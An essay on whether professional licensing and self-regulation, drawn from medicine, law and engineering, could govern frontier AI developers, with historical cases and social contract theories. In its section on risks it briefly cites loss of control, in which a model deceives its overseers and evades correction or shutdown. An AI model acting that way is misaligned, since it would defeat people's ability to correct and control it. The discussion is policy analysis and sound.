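# Professional licensing and self-regulation as a model for governing frontier AI developers

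## Licences, professions and frontier AI developers

An occupational licence is legal permission to do a defined kind of work that is prohibited without it. Doctors and lawyers need one in most countries, as do engineers in the United States who offer their services to the public. In these occupations the licence is part of a larger exchange, known as the professional bargain. Members get a monopoly on certain tasks and a good deal of say over who joins them, what rules they work under and what happens to colleagues who break those rules. In return, they accept duties of competence, candour and protection of the public.

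Some writers on AI policy want to extend professional licensing to the people who build AI systems. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) proposed requiring AI engineers to complete accredited training, hold a licence and follow a code written by independent engineers. Those who fall short would face suspension, loss of their licence or a malpractice suit. Other writers would prefer to license the firms or the models.

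A profession, in the sense relevant to these proposals, is an occupation with specialised knowledge, a code of conduct, control over entry and a declared duty to the public. Self-regulation means that the regulated people or firms make the rules, admit members or impose discipline themselves. An industry can regulate itself without licences, and a licensed occupation may have little self-regulation.

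### Registration, certification and licensing

The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for US state governments, distinguishes three kinds of control. Under registration, a person gives the state a name, an address and a description of services, but need not prove any training. Certification is a credential that shows competence. Anyone may do the work without it, but only holders may use the certified title. Under licensing, only licence holders may use the title or do the work. The tasks reserved for them are called the scope of practice.

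A credential's name is a poor guide to its type. Many American nursing assistants are called "certified nurse aides", but they may not do the job in a federally regulated nursing home without the certificate, so in legal effect it is a licence. Many physicians hold a state licence and also a specialty certificate from a private board, which employers value. The type depends on whether people need the credential to do the work and whether they must prove competence to get it. Registration is compulsory but requires no proof of competence, certification is voluntary but requires proof, and a licence is compulsory and requires proof.

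Licensing has economic costs. In material published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the labour economist Morris Kleiner described it as a state-enforced economic monopoly. He gave the example of dental hygienists, whom the law bars from certain tasks and from opening their own offices because it reserves that work for dentists. Nebraska accordingly treats licensing as most appropriate when four conditions, quoted by the National Governors Association, are met: the work could harm the public enough to justify restricting entry; practitioners are highly independent and hard to supervise closely; the scope of practice is clearly distinguishable from that of other regulated professions; and that scope does not consist mostly of things in the public domain. AI development arguably meets the condition about harm, but a research engineer who works in a team, under managers, on the employer's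 computers, fits the condition about independence rather badly.

### Licensing a person, a firm or a product

A doctor's licence belongs to the doctor, who keeps it when moving to another hospital. Governments also license firms, such as banks, and approve products, such as new drugs. Engineering law has to address how licensed individuals relate to the firms they work for. For example, a bill in the Wyoming Legislature (2011) defined an engineering "firm" as a business that offers the public the professional services of its licensed personnel. The firm sells the service, but the state has checked the competence of the individuals.

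What an AI regulator can control depends on whether it licenses individuals, licenses firms or approves products. A licence for individuals governs who may do the work and lets a board remove someone from it. A firm's licence can carry conditions about security, testing and internal management that no single employee could meet. Product approval determines whether a particular model may go into use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) considers licensing the deployment of the most capable models, and potentially their development. The lighter measures it discusses are registration and reporting, which would let regulators see what developers are doing, and voluntary certification against safety standards.

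Sharma argues for licensing people partly to protect competition. Licences for companies or products would, in Sharma's view, entrench incumbents, whereas a licensed engineer could leave a large firm and start a new one with a credential that investors and clients recognise. This argument has less force at the frontier than elsewhere in AI, because the engineer would still lack the resources to develop an advanced model, which by Sharma's own account only a handful of companies have.

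### The bargain in medicine, law and engineering

Medicine is the usual model. *Professionalism and Medicine's Social Contract with Society* (Cruess and Cruess, 2004) describes what doctors and society expect of each other. Doctors expect a monopoly under the licensing laws, autonomy in treating patients, self-regulation within legal limits, trust, status and a reasonable income. Society expects competence that the profession guarantees, service that puts the patient first, integrity, attention to the public good and, more recently, openness to outsiders. Much of this contract is unwritten, and theorists disagree about what kind of contract it is.

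Lawyers owe duties to more parties. Under the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Preamble* to the state's rules of professional conduct, a lawyer owes clients competence, diligence and confidentiality, owes the other side honesty and the legal system respect, and should help ensure that other lawyers follow the rules. The profession is "largely self-governing", in the preamble's words, but ultimate authority over it rests largely with the courts. In California, for example, the state Supreme Court has the power to admit lawyers, with the State Bar acting as its administrative arm, under the California Rules of Court's *Rule 9.3. Inherent power of Supreme Court* (2025).

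Engineering boards resemble medical ones. The *Wyoming Administrative Code* covers licence applications, continuing competence, disciplinary procedure and a code of ethics. A 2007 bill in the Wyoming Legislature tied engineering practice to safeguarding life, health or property.

| In US states | Medicine | Law | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits | State medical board | State supreme court, often through a bar agency | State engineering board |
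| What only members may do | Diagnose and treat patients as a physician | Represent clients and give legal advice | Offer the public engineering services on which life, health or property depends |
| What members owe | Competence, loyalty to the patient, integrity, a share in self-regulation | Competence, diligence, confidentiality, honesty, duties to the courts | Competence kept up to date, an ethics code, public safety |
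| Who disciplines | State medical board | State supreme court, through a bar or disciplinary agency | State engineering board |
| Who can overrule the profession | Legislature; courts on appeal | State supreme court; legislatures have limited power | Legislature; courts on appeal |

None of these professions governs itself completely. A state medical board is a government body, although doctors usually fill most of its seats. A profession has power because it supplies the members of such boards and drafts the standards they apply, and because outsiders are reluctant to second-guess either. Legislatures can withdraw that power, and some have done so.

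### How the arrangements arose

After the American Revolution, many states left control of entry to the medical profession to medical societies. According to *The History of the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2012), nearly every state then repealed its penalties for unlicensed practice, starting with Illinois in 1826, as suspicion of privilege grew and homoeopaths and herbalists won followers. The historian James Mohr, in *Tell Me Mohr*, instead holds that legislatures consistently refused to require licences before the 1870s. On both accounts, almost anyone could practise medicine in the 1850s. State boards spread from the 1870s. The Illinois board, which dates from an 1877 law, checked doctors' credentials and by 1883 had identified 24 medical schools whose graduates could not get a licence. *The History of the Federation of State Medical Boards* describes public protection as one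 motive for licensing, but the profession's wish for autonomy and prestige as a stronger one. It appeared in a journal of medical regulation, so there is no obvious reason to think it understates the concern for public protection.

In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a state's power to license doctors. An 1882 West Virginia law required every practitioner to have a degree from a reputable medical college, ten years' continuous practice in the state before March 1881, or a pass in an examination by the state Board of Health. Dent, a physician, had practised only since 1876, and his diploma came from an "eclectic" college, one that mixed different schools of medicine, which the board did not consider reputable. He kept practising without a certificate and was convicted and fined fifty dollars. Upholding the conviction, Justice Field reasoned that everyone may need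 a doctor, but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill" that a doctor has, so the public must rely on a licence from someone who can. The state may set stringent requirements if they are appropriate to the calling and a candidate can meet them by reasonable study. It may also add requirements as knowledge advances, which is relevant to a field that changes as fast as AI.

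Wyoming passed the first US engineering licence law in 1907, in response to inaccurate maps. Clarence Johnston, who became the state engineer in 1903, had found that untrained people were drawing the maps that accompanied claims to irrigation water, and that their errors made it hard to supervise the state's supply. He and several colleagues wrote the bill. According to *Professional Regulation*, by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the law required people who presented themselves to the public as engineers or land surveyors to register, and set up a board of examiners. Every state had an engineering licence law by 1950, but NSPE estimates that only about 28 per cent of the 1.8 million engineers working in the country are licensed. Many of the rest rely on exemptions for engineers in industry.

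Lawyers took another route, through the courts. For a century after independence legislatures and courts shared control of the bar, and when they clashed the legislature was at least as likely to prevail. Alpert (1983), in *The Inherent Power of the Courts to Regulate the Practice of Law*, dates the shift towards judicial control to the decades after 1876. In *Splane's Petition* (1889) Pennsylvania's highest court refused to admit a man who relied on a statute, because it held that admission was a judicial question. Illinois followed in *In re Day* (1899). Its supreme court had raised the required period of law-school study from two years to three, and it struck down a statute exempting students already enrolled. Judges argued that lawyers were officers of the court and that the separation of powers protected them from legislators. Alpert thinks the motive was largely protective, with established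 lawyers alarmed at newcomers, many of them immigrants, from night schools and "diploma mills". Rigertas (2009), in *Lobbying and Litigating Against "Legal Bootleggers"*, finds a similar pattern in the 1930s and 1940s, when the organised bar persuaded state courts that legislatures could not even define the practice of law. AI developers have no comparable branch of government to protect them from legislators.

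Self-government this strong is largely an Anglo-American pattern. In *Professionalism, laws and kings*, Cruess and Cruess (1997) wrote that the state sets and maintains the standards in France and Germany. German states historically ran examination commissions and certified aspiring professionals (McClelland, 1982). In *Similarities in Contexts and Theorizing*, Evetts (2012) links this system to the training of civil servants, which became a model for academic occupations outside government. In Britain and the United States, associations of self-employed practitioners had more control over education, examination and licensing.

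The contrast is easy to exaggerate. French "orders" and German "chambers" of doctors and lawyers have public-law status and make their own rules on entry and conduct. In *Bringing the State back in the study of professions*, Le Bianic (2003) concludes from the case of French psychologists that the usual picture of a single strong state directing its professions is too simple. The state first employed psychologists in large numbers after 1945, but they gradually freed themselves from its control. Evetts argues that markets, managers and European rules have since removed most of the difference. Still, French and German patients have competent doctors, and a government that wants professional standards from AI developers need not delegate as much standard-setting as American states delegated to their bars.

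### Frontier developers and the risks at issue

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Regulators often identify them by setting a threshold for the computation used to train a model. Anderljung and colleagues proposed computation as an initial test in 2023 but expected it to need refinement, since better data or algorithms can also produce a leading model. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition says "could" because much of what they would ask of a developer has to happen before anyone knows what the model can do.

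The researchers and engineers at these firms collect large amounts of text and other data and train a model on them, usually to predict the next fragment of text. They then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones. They test what it can do, including things nobody intended, and "red-team" it, which means attacking it to find its failures. The firm decides whether to release the model and whether to offer it through a chatbot, through an interface on which other companies build products, or as a download that anyone may run. The firm continues to monitor the model after release. Several of these steps call for the kind of judgement that professions claim to exercise, but that judgement is spread across teams and executives, and no one person has a role equivalent to that of a surgeon or an engineer of record.

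Misuse is the most familiar harm. Anderljung and colleagues gave the examples of a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon and one that supplies the means for a catastrophic cyberattack. Another danger is loss of control, in which a model might deceive the people in charge of it and evade their efforts to correct or stop it. Both are harder to manage because dangerous abilities can appear without warning in training, safeguards on a released model are difficult to make reliable, and a model that spreads beyond its developer can escape those safeguards altogether. The group, which included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft who did not speak for their employers, judged that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection without government intervention.

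Many of the people an AI product puts at risk never bought it. Sharma compares them to citizens who are on a bridge when it collapses, although the city commissioned the bridge. Customers stand to lose less than third parties do, so they bargain for too little care. The reasoning in *Dent* was quite different, because there the licence protected a patient who chose a doctor but could not judge the doctor's skill. Many business customers of an AI firm can judge the product quite well and be content with it, while other people bear the risk. Engineering is a closer precedent than medicine, and a scheme for AI would have to give licence holders a duty to the public that can override the wishes of their client or employer.

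### The decisions a designer faces

Anyone deciding whether to offer AI developers the professional bargain faces a series of choices, and the early ones limit the later ones.

1. Is there enough agreed knowledge about safe AI development to examine people on it and hold them to it? If not, certification or registration may be as much as the field can bear.
2. Who should need a licence (individuals, firms or both), for which tasks, and which models should need approval of their own?
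3. How high should the entry bar be, given that a higher one keeps out capable people as well as careless ones?
4. What duties come with the licence, and what happens to an employee who honours them against an employer's orders?
5. Who investigates and punishes breaches, and who steps in if colleagues prove lenient?
6. How much rule-making should the firms do for themselves? They might act through a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body of regulated firms that writes and enforces rules for them. The designer must then decide what power to give the supervisor, the government agency that approves an SRO's rules and can overrule it.
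7. What will constitutional, administrative and competition law allow such a body to do?

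## What society and a profession owe each other

These choices are easier to make with a view of what the professional bargain is for. A social contract account explains or justifies the bargain as an agreement, actual or hypothetical, between a profession and society. Doctors have developed this idea in the most detail. A rival view from engineering ethics is that the important agreement is the one among practitioners. Some sociologists think that talk of a contract flatters occupations that mainly wanted to control a market.

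### Medicine's contract with society

Richard and Sylvia Cruess, physicians at McGill University in Canada, have written about medicine's social contract since the 1990s. In *Professionalism and Medicine's Social Contract* (Cruess and Cruess, 2014), they point out that each party to the contract consists of several groups. On one side are individual doctors and their associations, specialty societies and regulatory bodies, which often disagree. On the other are patients, the wider public and the government, which is itself divided between politicians, civil servants and managers. Doctors have obligations to patients and to the government, and the government has obligations to patients. Commercial interests, the media and the other health professions influence the terms without being parties.

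Besides competence and integrity, governments want doctors to comply with health law, work in teams and give objective policy advice, though governments often ignore that advice. Doctors want a say in policy and a health system with enough money and staff for them to do their jobs. *Professionalism, Communities of Practice, and Medicine's Social Contract* (Cruess and Cruess, 2020) also lists a balanced lifestyle and patients who take some responsibility for their own health among doctors' expectations. Some of the expectations on the two sides conflict. A doctor who spends heavily on one patient leaves less for the others, and Cruess and Cruess hold that the duty to the individual patient must take priority. AI regulators should hesitate to copy that ranking, because third parties bear so much of the risk from AI.

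The written parts of the contract include licensing laws, the statutes that set up regulators, published codes of ethics and the laws that create a national health system. Care, compassion and commitment are unwritten because no legislature can impose them. They have to come from a doctor's sense of what it is to be a doctor, which students acquire as they train among older colleagues. The philosopher Norman Daniels, whom Cruess and Cruess follow here, argues that society and the profession negotiate an ideal of the good physician, and that new doctors must accept all the obligations that come with it.

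Society can revise its contract with a profession slowly or all at once. The patients' rights movement took decades to change the doctor's role from deciding for patients to advising them. The laws that created national health plans in Britain and Canada changed the contract as soon as they passed, though only after long negotiations with doctors. *The Medical Profession and Self-Regulation* (Cruess and Cruess, 2005) stresses that the profession's regulatory powers are delegated, so society can reclaim them, as the British government later did in part. Doctors, for their part, can bargain for better terms or change their behaviour, and a doctor who feels cheated of autonomy and respect may start to act like any other entrepreneur.

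In most rich countries, a national or regional medical association, often a union, negotiates with the government or its agent. The United States has no equivalent arrangement, partly because it has no single national health plan. The American Medical Association could not speak for the profession in any case, since well under a third of practising doctors belonged to it when Cruess and Cruess wrote. The terms come instead from many separate negotiations in which commercial firms have a large say, and doctors' duties to patients often conflict with their obligations to employers or insurers. A bargain with AI developers in the United States would probably start from a similar position.

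### Where the contract idea comes from

Cruess and Cruess credit the sociologist Paul Starr with first describing the relationship between medicine and society as a contract. Starr wrote in 1982 that changes in health care were redrawing that contract and subjecting doctors to the discipline of politics or markets. At about the same time Rudolf Klein, a historian of British health policy, described the National Health Service as the product of a bargain in which doctors supported the new system and kept their autonomy and privileges. Both were describing history, and a contract in that descriptive sense does not oblige anyone to do anything.

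The two physicians use political philosophy to explain the obligation. J. W. Gough, who wrote a history of social contract theory in 1957, held that the parties' rights and duties are reciprocal, and that when both parties recognise this, they have a relationship which "by analogy can be called a social contract", even without a signed agreement. The physicians also draw on John Rawls's idea of legitimate expectations, which are claims that people acquire by acting on publicly known rules. Students who train for ten years because the law will protect their practice have such a claim, as do patients who trust a stranger because that person is licensed.

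Rawls wrote about the basic institutions of a whole society, and his theory applies only indirectly to a self-regulating profession. He did not count health among the primary goods that a just society distributes, although he thought people need health care to be cooperating members of society over a complete life. Daniels went further and derived a claim to health care from fair equality of opportunity. These arguments support access to doctors, but they do not show that doctors should regulate themselves, since a state could provide that access by employing doctors and having civil servants regulate them.

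*Precis for Ties that Bind* (Donaldson and Dunfee, 2000) adds a theory of business ethics with two levels of contract. The upper level is a hypothetical agreement on ground rules among everyone who takes part in economic life. These people would bring deep moral convictions but would also want freedom to form communities with their own ways of working. They would therefore leave each community "moral free space" within limits that hold everywhere, called hypernorms. The lower level consists of real agreements within communities such as industries and professions. A norm that most members accept counts as authentic if they can speak against it and can leave the community, and an authentic norm binds them unless it conflicts with a hypernorm.

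Cruess and Cruess borrow the two levels but replace the small contract among members of a community with one between medicine and society, still inside the larger contract. The change affects outsiders. Under the original, if engineers at AI companies accepted a norm of rapid release and were all free to object or resign, the norm would be authentic in Donaldson and Dunfee's sense, and only the hypernorms would protect the public. The theory has no settled list of hypernorms, only clues to them such as agreement among religions, philosophies and cultures. Critics who follow Jürgen Habermas also objected that theorists cannot reason their way to universal norms without hearing from the people affected. Donaldson accepted in 2017 that he and Dunfee had neglected this.

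### Licence, mandate and the "grand bargain"

In *Licence and Mandate*, a chapter of a 1958 book, the sociologist Everett Hughes distinguished two things an occupation can win, a licence and a mandate. Licence is society's permission to do what other people may not. It is wider than an occupational licence and may include permission to live a little differently. Schneewind, a historian who uses Hughes's terms, notes that strong licence includes a monopoly on judging colleagues' success, and that some occupations hold a licence to manage dangerous substances or knowledge. A mandate is the authority to tell other people how to act and think in the occupation's field. With the weakest mandate, workers can only get others to give them room. A modern doctor's mandate covers the working conditions of nurses and technicians, and the clergy's mandate in a strictly Catholic country extends to what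 people believe.

This distinction is useful for AI because a government can grant the licence without the mandate. It can allow a developer to train a dangerous model, under conditions, without giving the developer authority to decide how much danger everyone else should accept. In medicine the licence and the mandate developed together, and doctors who had permission to treat disease also came to decide much of how hospitals should run.

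Susskind and Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, call this arrangement the "grand bargain" and give it a simpler rationale: no one can know everything. People need practical expertise that they lack, and in a society that kept its knowledge in print, citizens and the state appointed professions as gatekeepers to it. The bargain's terms, as quoted from the book in *The Future of the Professions by Richard and Daniel Susskind*, an article on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle, are close to those of medicine's contract but put more weight on affordable, accessible and reliable services.

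The Susskinds think the bargain is failing. They say that most people cannot afford first-rate professionals, the methods are old-fashioned, the best expertise reaches only a few, and some of the obscurity looks deliberate, such as the wigs and arcane language of British courts. They see the professions as a solution to a problem, which society should stop protecting when a better one comes along, and they expect increasingly capable machines to be that better solution in the long run. A grand bargain with AI developers would therefore appoint new gatekeepers just as technology was undermining the case for the old ones. Scarce expertise alone could hardly justify it. The main reason would have to be that some capabilities are too dangerous to share freely, which was never a large part of the argument for the bargain with doctors or lawyers.

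### An agreement among practitioners

The philosopher Michael Davis denies that a profession's duties come from a deal with society. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) compares three explanations of why professions have codes, including imitation of medicine and law and a contract with society. Imitation does not explain why engineers care what their codes contain, or why the first American engineering codes followed a British engineering code rather than the American Bar Association's. Under the contract explanation, a profession adopts a code in return for high income and prestige. But society recognised engineering as a profession without caring which of several competing codes engineers adopted. Much of the early codes also concerned how engineers should treat each other, and some of those rules, such as a ban on supplanting a fellow engineer, were if anything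 against the public's interest.

They prefer to explain a code as a convention among people who want to serve the same ideal, which for engineers is the efficient making of safe and useful things. Each engineer faces pressure to cut corners, and the code protects her from being undercut by the others. If she refuses alone, she is expressing a personal qualm, and her employer can find someone less fussy. If engineers generally refuse, the employer gains little by replacing her, and her objection counts as professional judgement.

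Luegenbiehl and Davis use the example of the night before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986. Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at the rocket maker Morton Thiokol, had recommended against launching because the seals in the boosters might fail in the cold. His boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund changed his mind, the shuttle launched, and all seven astronauts died. Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that Lund could not have defended his decision by pointing to his job or his company's future, since a code that let engineers make exceptions on those grounds would protect nobody. The argument depends on other engineers generally following the code. If they do not, an engineer has no professional reason to obey it.

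On this view, a profession can exist without any privileges, and society has a reason to grant them only if it wants to support the profession's ideal in the way its members have chosen to serve it. A legislature would therefore look for a working practice before offering protection. This order is appealing because a promise is more credible from people who have already made sacrifices to keep it than from people who hope to be rewarded for it.

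But a convention among practitioners may leave the public out. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers' 1912 code made the client's or employer's interest the engineer's first professional obligation, and the engineer owed the public little beyond accurate information. Later codes put public safety first. Luegenbiehl and Davis explain that rational engineers would want this because they and the people they care about are also members of the public. The same reasoning should apply to AI staff where a catastrophe could reach anyone, but it is less reassuring about harms to people the staff will never meet.

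### Professions as winners of markets

Magali Sarfatti Larson's *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) starts from the market for expertise, which is hard to sell because buyers cannot inspect it. An occupation solves this problem by standardising its members' training, and control of that training also lets it limit their number. Members can then turn scarce knowledge into income and social standing. Their declared duty to the public helps them win and keep this position, whether or not they believe in it.

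Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) describes how professions compete for control over kinds of problem, which Abbott calls jurisdictions. They press their claims in the workplace, before the public and in law. A profession holds a jurisdiction as long as its abstract knowledge gives it a convincing way to diagnose and treat the problem, and when its jurisdiction grows or shrinks, neighbouring professions have to adjust. AI safety is a contested jurisdiction because machine learning researchers, security specialists, biologists, auditors and lawyers can all claim parts of it. A licence written around any one group's skills would give that group control of the field.

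The hostility of established American lawyers to night schools, and of physicians to their irregular rivals, fits this picture well. Licensing may still do good, since a doctor can want a monopoly for the income and still be safer than the quack it excludes. But Larson and Abbott do weaken a profession's claim that it needs protection, because its members would make that claim whether or not it was true.

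Eliot Freidson came to defend much of what he had earlier attacked. Cruess and Cruess cite his 1970 book on medical dominance, together with Larson, for the charge that doctors had abused their privileges and that their self-regulation was seriously flawed. Critics accused doctors of applying weak standards inconsistently and of using collegiality to shield poor performers. In *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001), Freidson argued that professional control is a distinct way of organising work, alongside the market, where customers decide, and bureaucracy, where managers decide. He argued that specialised work requiring discretion suffers when customers or managers dictate it. The earlier criticism can still hold, because professional control can be the best of the three arrangements for such work and still produce abuses.

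Doctors have welcomed this defence. *Competence-based education misses the essence of the medical profession* restates it as a claim that self-regulation, if doctors do it well, protects patients from too much government and commercial influence. Cruess and Cruess report that most objective observers again believe self-regulation is better than external regulation, but both are physicians and so not ideal judges of who is objective. In AI, the defence works better for engineers and researchers than for their employers, because a frontier developer is itself one of the commercial powers from which Freidson wanted to protect professional judgement.

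### Objections to the contract

Nobody signed this contract, as its critics point out. Cruess and Cruess agree that no comprehensive document exists, and claim only that medicine and society behave as if there were one. Luegenbiehl and Davis give a stronger reply in defending their own idea of an agreement among engineers. Courts sometimes find a contract "implied in law", based on what it is fair to require of someone who has taken a benefit. An engineer who never promised to follow a code has still benefited from being an engineer. A licensed doctor has likewise accepted a monopoly at other people's expense. This is a good answer for the profession's side, because joining is voluntary and the benefit is large, but it doesn't show that the public agreed.

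The public's consent is much harder to find. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025), a study of AI in government, distinguishes explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent, and the distinction works for professions too. Almost no member of the public has explicitly agreed to a medical monopoly. Tacit consent, in John Locke's theory, comes from enjoying a government's benefits while being free to leave. A sick person has no such freedom, because the monopoly exists to remove unlicensed alternatives. Chung and Schiff find the same problem with automated public services that people cannot avoid. A person harmed by a stranger's use of an AI model is in a still worse position, having neither used the model nor had a chance to refuse it.

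Hypothetical consent asks what reasonable people would accept under fair conditions. Rawls imagined them choosing without knowing their own talents or place in society. People who did not know whether they would be doctors or patients might well accept some licensing of surgeons, though probably not every limit that dentists have obtained on what dental hygienists may do. Robert Nozick rejected the whole method because people's hypothetical agreement to a rule gives no one permission to impose it on them. His objection is fair against a private body that claims authority from an imagined agreement, but it has less force against a legislature, which already has authority and can use the thought experiment to decide how to exercise it.

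In practice, the legislature consents on the public's behalf, and voters can replace legislators who strike a bad bargain. No other body has a better claim to this role, since a profession cannot consent for the people it serves and its customers cannot consent for third parties. But a legislature represents only its own voters. A state's doctors mostly treat people in that state, whereas a model trained in California may affect people who have no vote in any American election. Chung and Schiff note this mismatch between AI's global reach and governments' territorial authority. They recommend procedures that come as close to consent as possible when people cannot realistically opt out, such as a period in which citizens can review and challenge new rules before they take effect. A regulator could hold such a period before approving a profession's standards, and hear from foreigners as well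 as citizens.

Another complaint is that the medical profession wrote both sides of the contract. *Re‐opening Pandora's box*, an article on who defines medical professionalism, argues that doctors guess at the public's expectations and infer them from the reaction to malpractice stories in the news. If so, the contract is historical guesswork at best and a fiction at worst. Cruess and Cruess would dispute some of this, since they regard patients' expectations as well documented. But their own history of the profession gives the complaint some support. They write that doctors won their privileges in the nineteenth century by persuading society that scientific medicine was superior and that doctors could be trusted. The profession also excluded women and minorities for generations, as they acknowledge, so a large part of the public had no voice on either side.

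The best reply is that outsiders can write the terms from now on. Regulators can ask the public directly and can appoint lay members to the bodies that set standards. But if outsiders gain enough control, the profession no longer regulates itself, as Cruess and Cruess observe of a proposal to give lay members a majority on Britain's General Medical Council. A designer of AI regulation who finds the complaint convincing may not mind giving up self-regulation.

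Professions can also use the idea of a social contract to excuse self-interest. *What moral weight should patient‐led demand have in clinical decisions*, an article on fertility treatment, warns that professional groups sometimes invoke their own morality to defend policies that benefit them more than the people they serve, and to deflect outside criticism. Occupations seeking recognition use the idea too. *How can chiropractic become a respected mainstream profession* describes a social contract in which professions get autonomy because lay people cannot judge their work. The article also uses the contract to argue against bad practice, since patients who must take a treatment on faith can reasonably expect it to rest on science. The idea can therefore restrain a profession or merely make it look good, depending on whether outsiders can recognise a breach. That requires specific duties,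 such as reporting a failed safety test, rather than vague ones such as "altruism".

### What each account would ask of a frontier developer

When applied to AI, the accounts differ on who the parties are and what they owe each other. Hughes, Larson and Abbott aimed to describe professions, not justify them, so the conditions attributed to them below are inferred from their descriptions.

| Account | Condition for granting the bargain | Who deals with whom | What developers get | What they owe | What counts as breach |
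|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruess and Cruess | Outsiders cannot easily judge the work, and the group can be trusted to police itself | Government, for the public; an association, for developers and their staff | Exclusive practice, autonomy, self-regulation | Competence, candour, the public's interest before their own | Failing a legitimate expectation, for example by shielding a careless colleague |
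| Hughes | The public accepts that someone must handle dangerous knowledge | The occupation and the public | Permission to do what others may not | Safe handling | Claiming authority beyond the permission |
| Susskind and Susskind | No better way exists to provide the expertise | Citizens and the state; the gatekeepers | Trust, independence, a gatekeeping role | Affordable, accessible and reliable service | Restricting access without good reason |
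| Donaldson and Dunfee | Members freely accept the norms, which respect hypernorms | Members with each other, within limits owed to everyone | Freedom to set their own norms | A voice and an exit for members; respect for hypernorms | Silencing staff, or violating a hypernorm |
| Luegenbiehl and Davis | Practitioners already cooperate to serve an ideal that society values | Practitioners with each other | Protection from being undercut; legal privileges if society chooses | Keeping to the code while others do | Profiting from others' restraint |
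| Larson and Abbott | Independent evidence that excluding rivals serves the public | The state and all the competing groups | Control of a market | Proof that the restriction is still needed | Using the rules to keep out competitors |
| Freidson (2001) | The work needs discretion that customers and managers cannot direct | The state and the practitioners | Control over their own work | Judgement independent of the employer | Letting commercial aims override that judgement |

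Even if AI work meets these conditions, a government has to decide whom to bargain with, since a frontier developer is a firm and most of the accounts were written about individuals. Starr's definition of a profession, which Cruess and Cruess adopt, requires a code of ethics that puts service ahead of profit, and a company with investors will find that hard to promise. The technical staff could promise it more easily, but they do not control the release of a model. In Lund's case, a code applied to him as an engineer, but the company that wanted the launch had made no equivalent commitment. A workable bargain would probably need two linked agreements, one in which the staff accept professional duties and one in which the firm agrees not to punish them for it.

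It is also less clear what society can offer AI developers than what it could offer doctors. Cruess, Cruess and Johnston (2004), in *Professionalism for Medicine*, describe the doctor's privilege as a monopoly over the use of a body of knowledge. Frontier developers already have something close to this, because they can keep their methods secret and few others can pay for the computation. Nineteenth-century doctors had no monopoly and badly wanted one, so legislatures had something to trade. A government that wants AI firms to accept duties would have to threaten to forbid what they now do freely, then permit it on conditions. That is a legitimate use of public power, but it is more like ordinary regulation than a bargain.

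Davis's theory suggests that the firms may want a rule that binds all of them. A developer that delays a model for more testing can lose customers to one that does not. A shared rule removes that disadvantage without a monopoly or much self-regulation. For this reason, his account seems the most useful guide to what a government should offer developers. The contract with society is the better guide to what it should demand of them, because practitioners left to themselves may write another code like that of 1912.

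The demands would have to name the people they protect. Even in modern engineering codes, Luegenbiehl and Davis found it unclear whether "the public" included the *Challenger* astronauts, who worked for Thiokol's client. An AI code could leave the same doubt about users, contractors who label data, or people abroad. It would also have to settle a conflict between access and safety. The Susskinds would want developers to spread expertise as widely and cheaply as they can, while a regulator worried about biological weapons would want them to hold some of it back. The terms must state which duty prevails for which capabilities, so that a developer isn't in breach whether it shares a capability or withholds it.

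Society would have obligations too. If a firm invests in safety because the government has promised it discretion over methods, it acquires a legitimate expectation in Rawls's sense. A government that changes the terms arbitrarily gives every developer a reason to take its profits early. Firms are still not entitled to the same terms forever, since doctors never were, and knowledge about AI changes faster than medical knowledge did. A fair contract would set out in advance how the government can revise it, what evidence would justify withdrawing a power, and how much notice a developer gets when there is no emergency.

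## Testing whether AI development is ready to be a profession

A government that offers the professional bargain too early may give a monopoly to people whose methods do not work, but waiting until the methods are settled leaves the public unprotected. Readiness is easier to judge in parts, because a field can have some of what a profession needs but not all of it. Examiners need a body of knowledge that practitioners agree on. Practitioners need a shared aim, someone they owe duties to, and methods for turning a principle such as avoiding harm into decisions at work. Somebody must also be able to hold them accountable when they fail.

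Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, set out most of these conditions while arguing that AI development lacked what makes ethics effective in medicine. Mittelstadt treated the aim and the duties as one condition and wrote about professional history and norms rather than agreed knowledge.

### The comparison with medicine

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Reviewers noticed that many of these sets closely resembled the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Mittelstadt doubted that the principles would achieve much without the institutions that support them in medicine.

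Doctors and patients broadly share the goal of improving the patient's health. An insurer that buys an AI system and the customer whose premium depends on it have no such common goal. AI developers also have no equivalent of the patient, whose interests come first in a conflict. Mittelstadt wrote that private companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders, and that employees who put the public first often face serious consequences.

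Doctors also had a long time to learn from their failures. The first code of the American Medical Association, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. More specific rules came after scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers had been through nothing comparable. They came from disciplines with different customs and worked in large teams on systems that no single person fully understood. Many would never learn how their decisions had affected anyone.

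Hospital doctors rarely have to reason from first principles, because they can draw on committees, precedents and detailed policies. A developer who promises a "fair" system has to choose between conflicting meanings of fairness, and can't justify that choice by saying that everyone agrees on the word. Methods existed for bringing ethical questions into a design project, but designers could not use them to build a particular value into a system, and struggled to tell how far the finished system reflected one.

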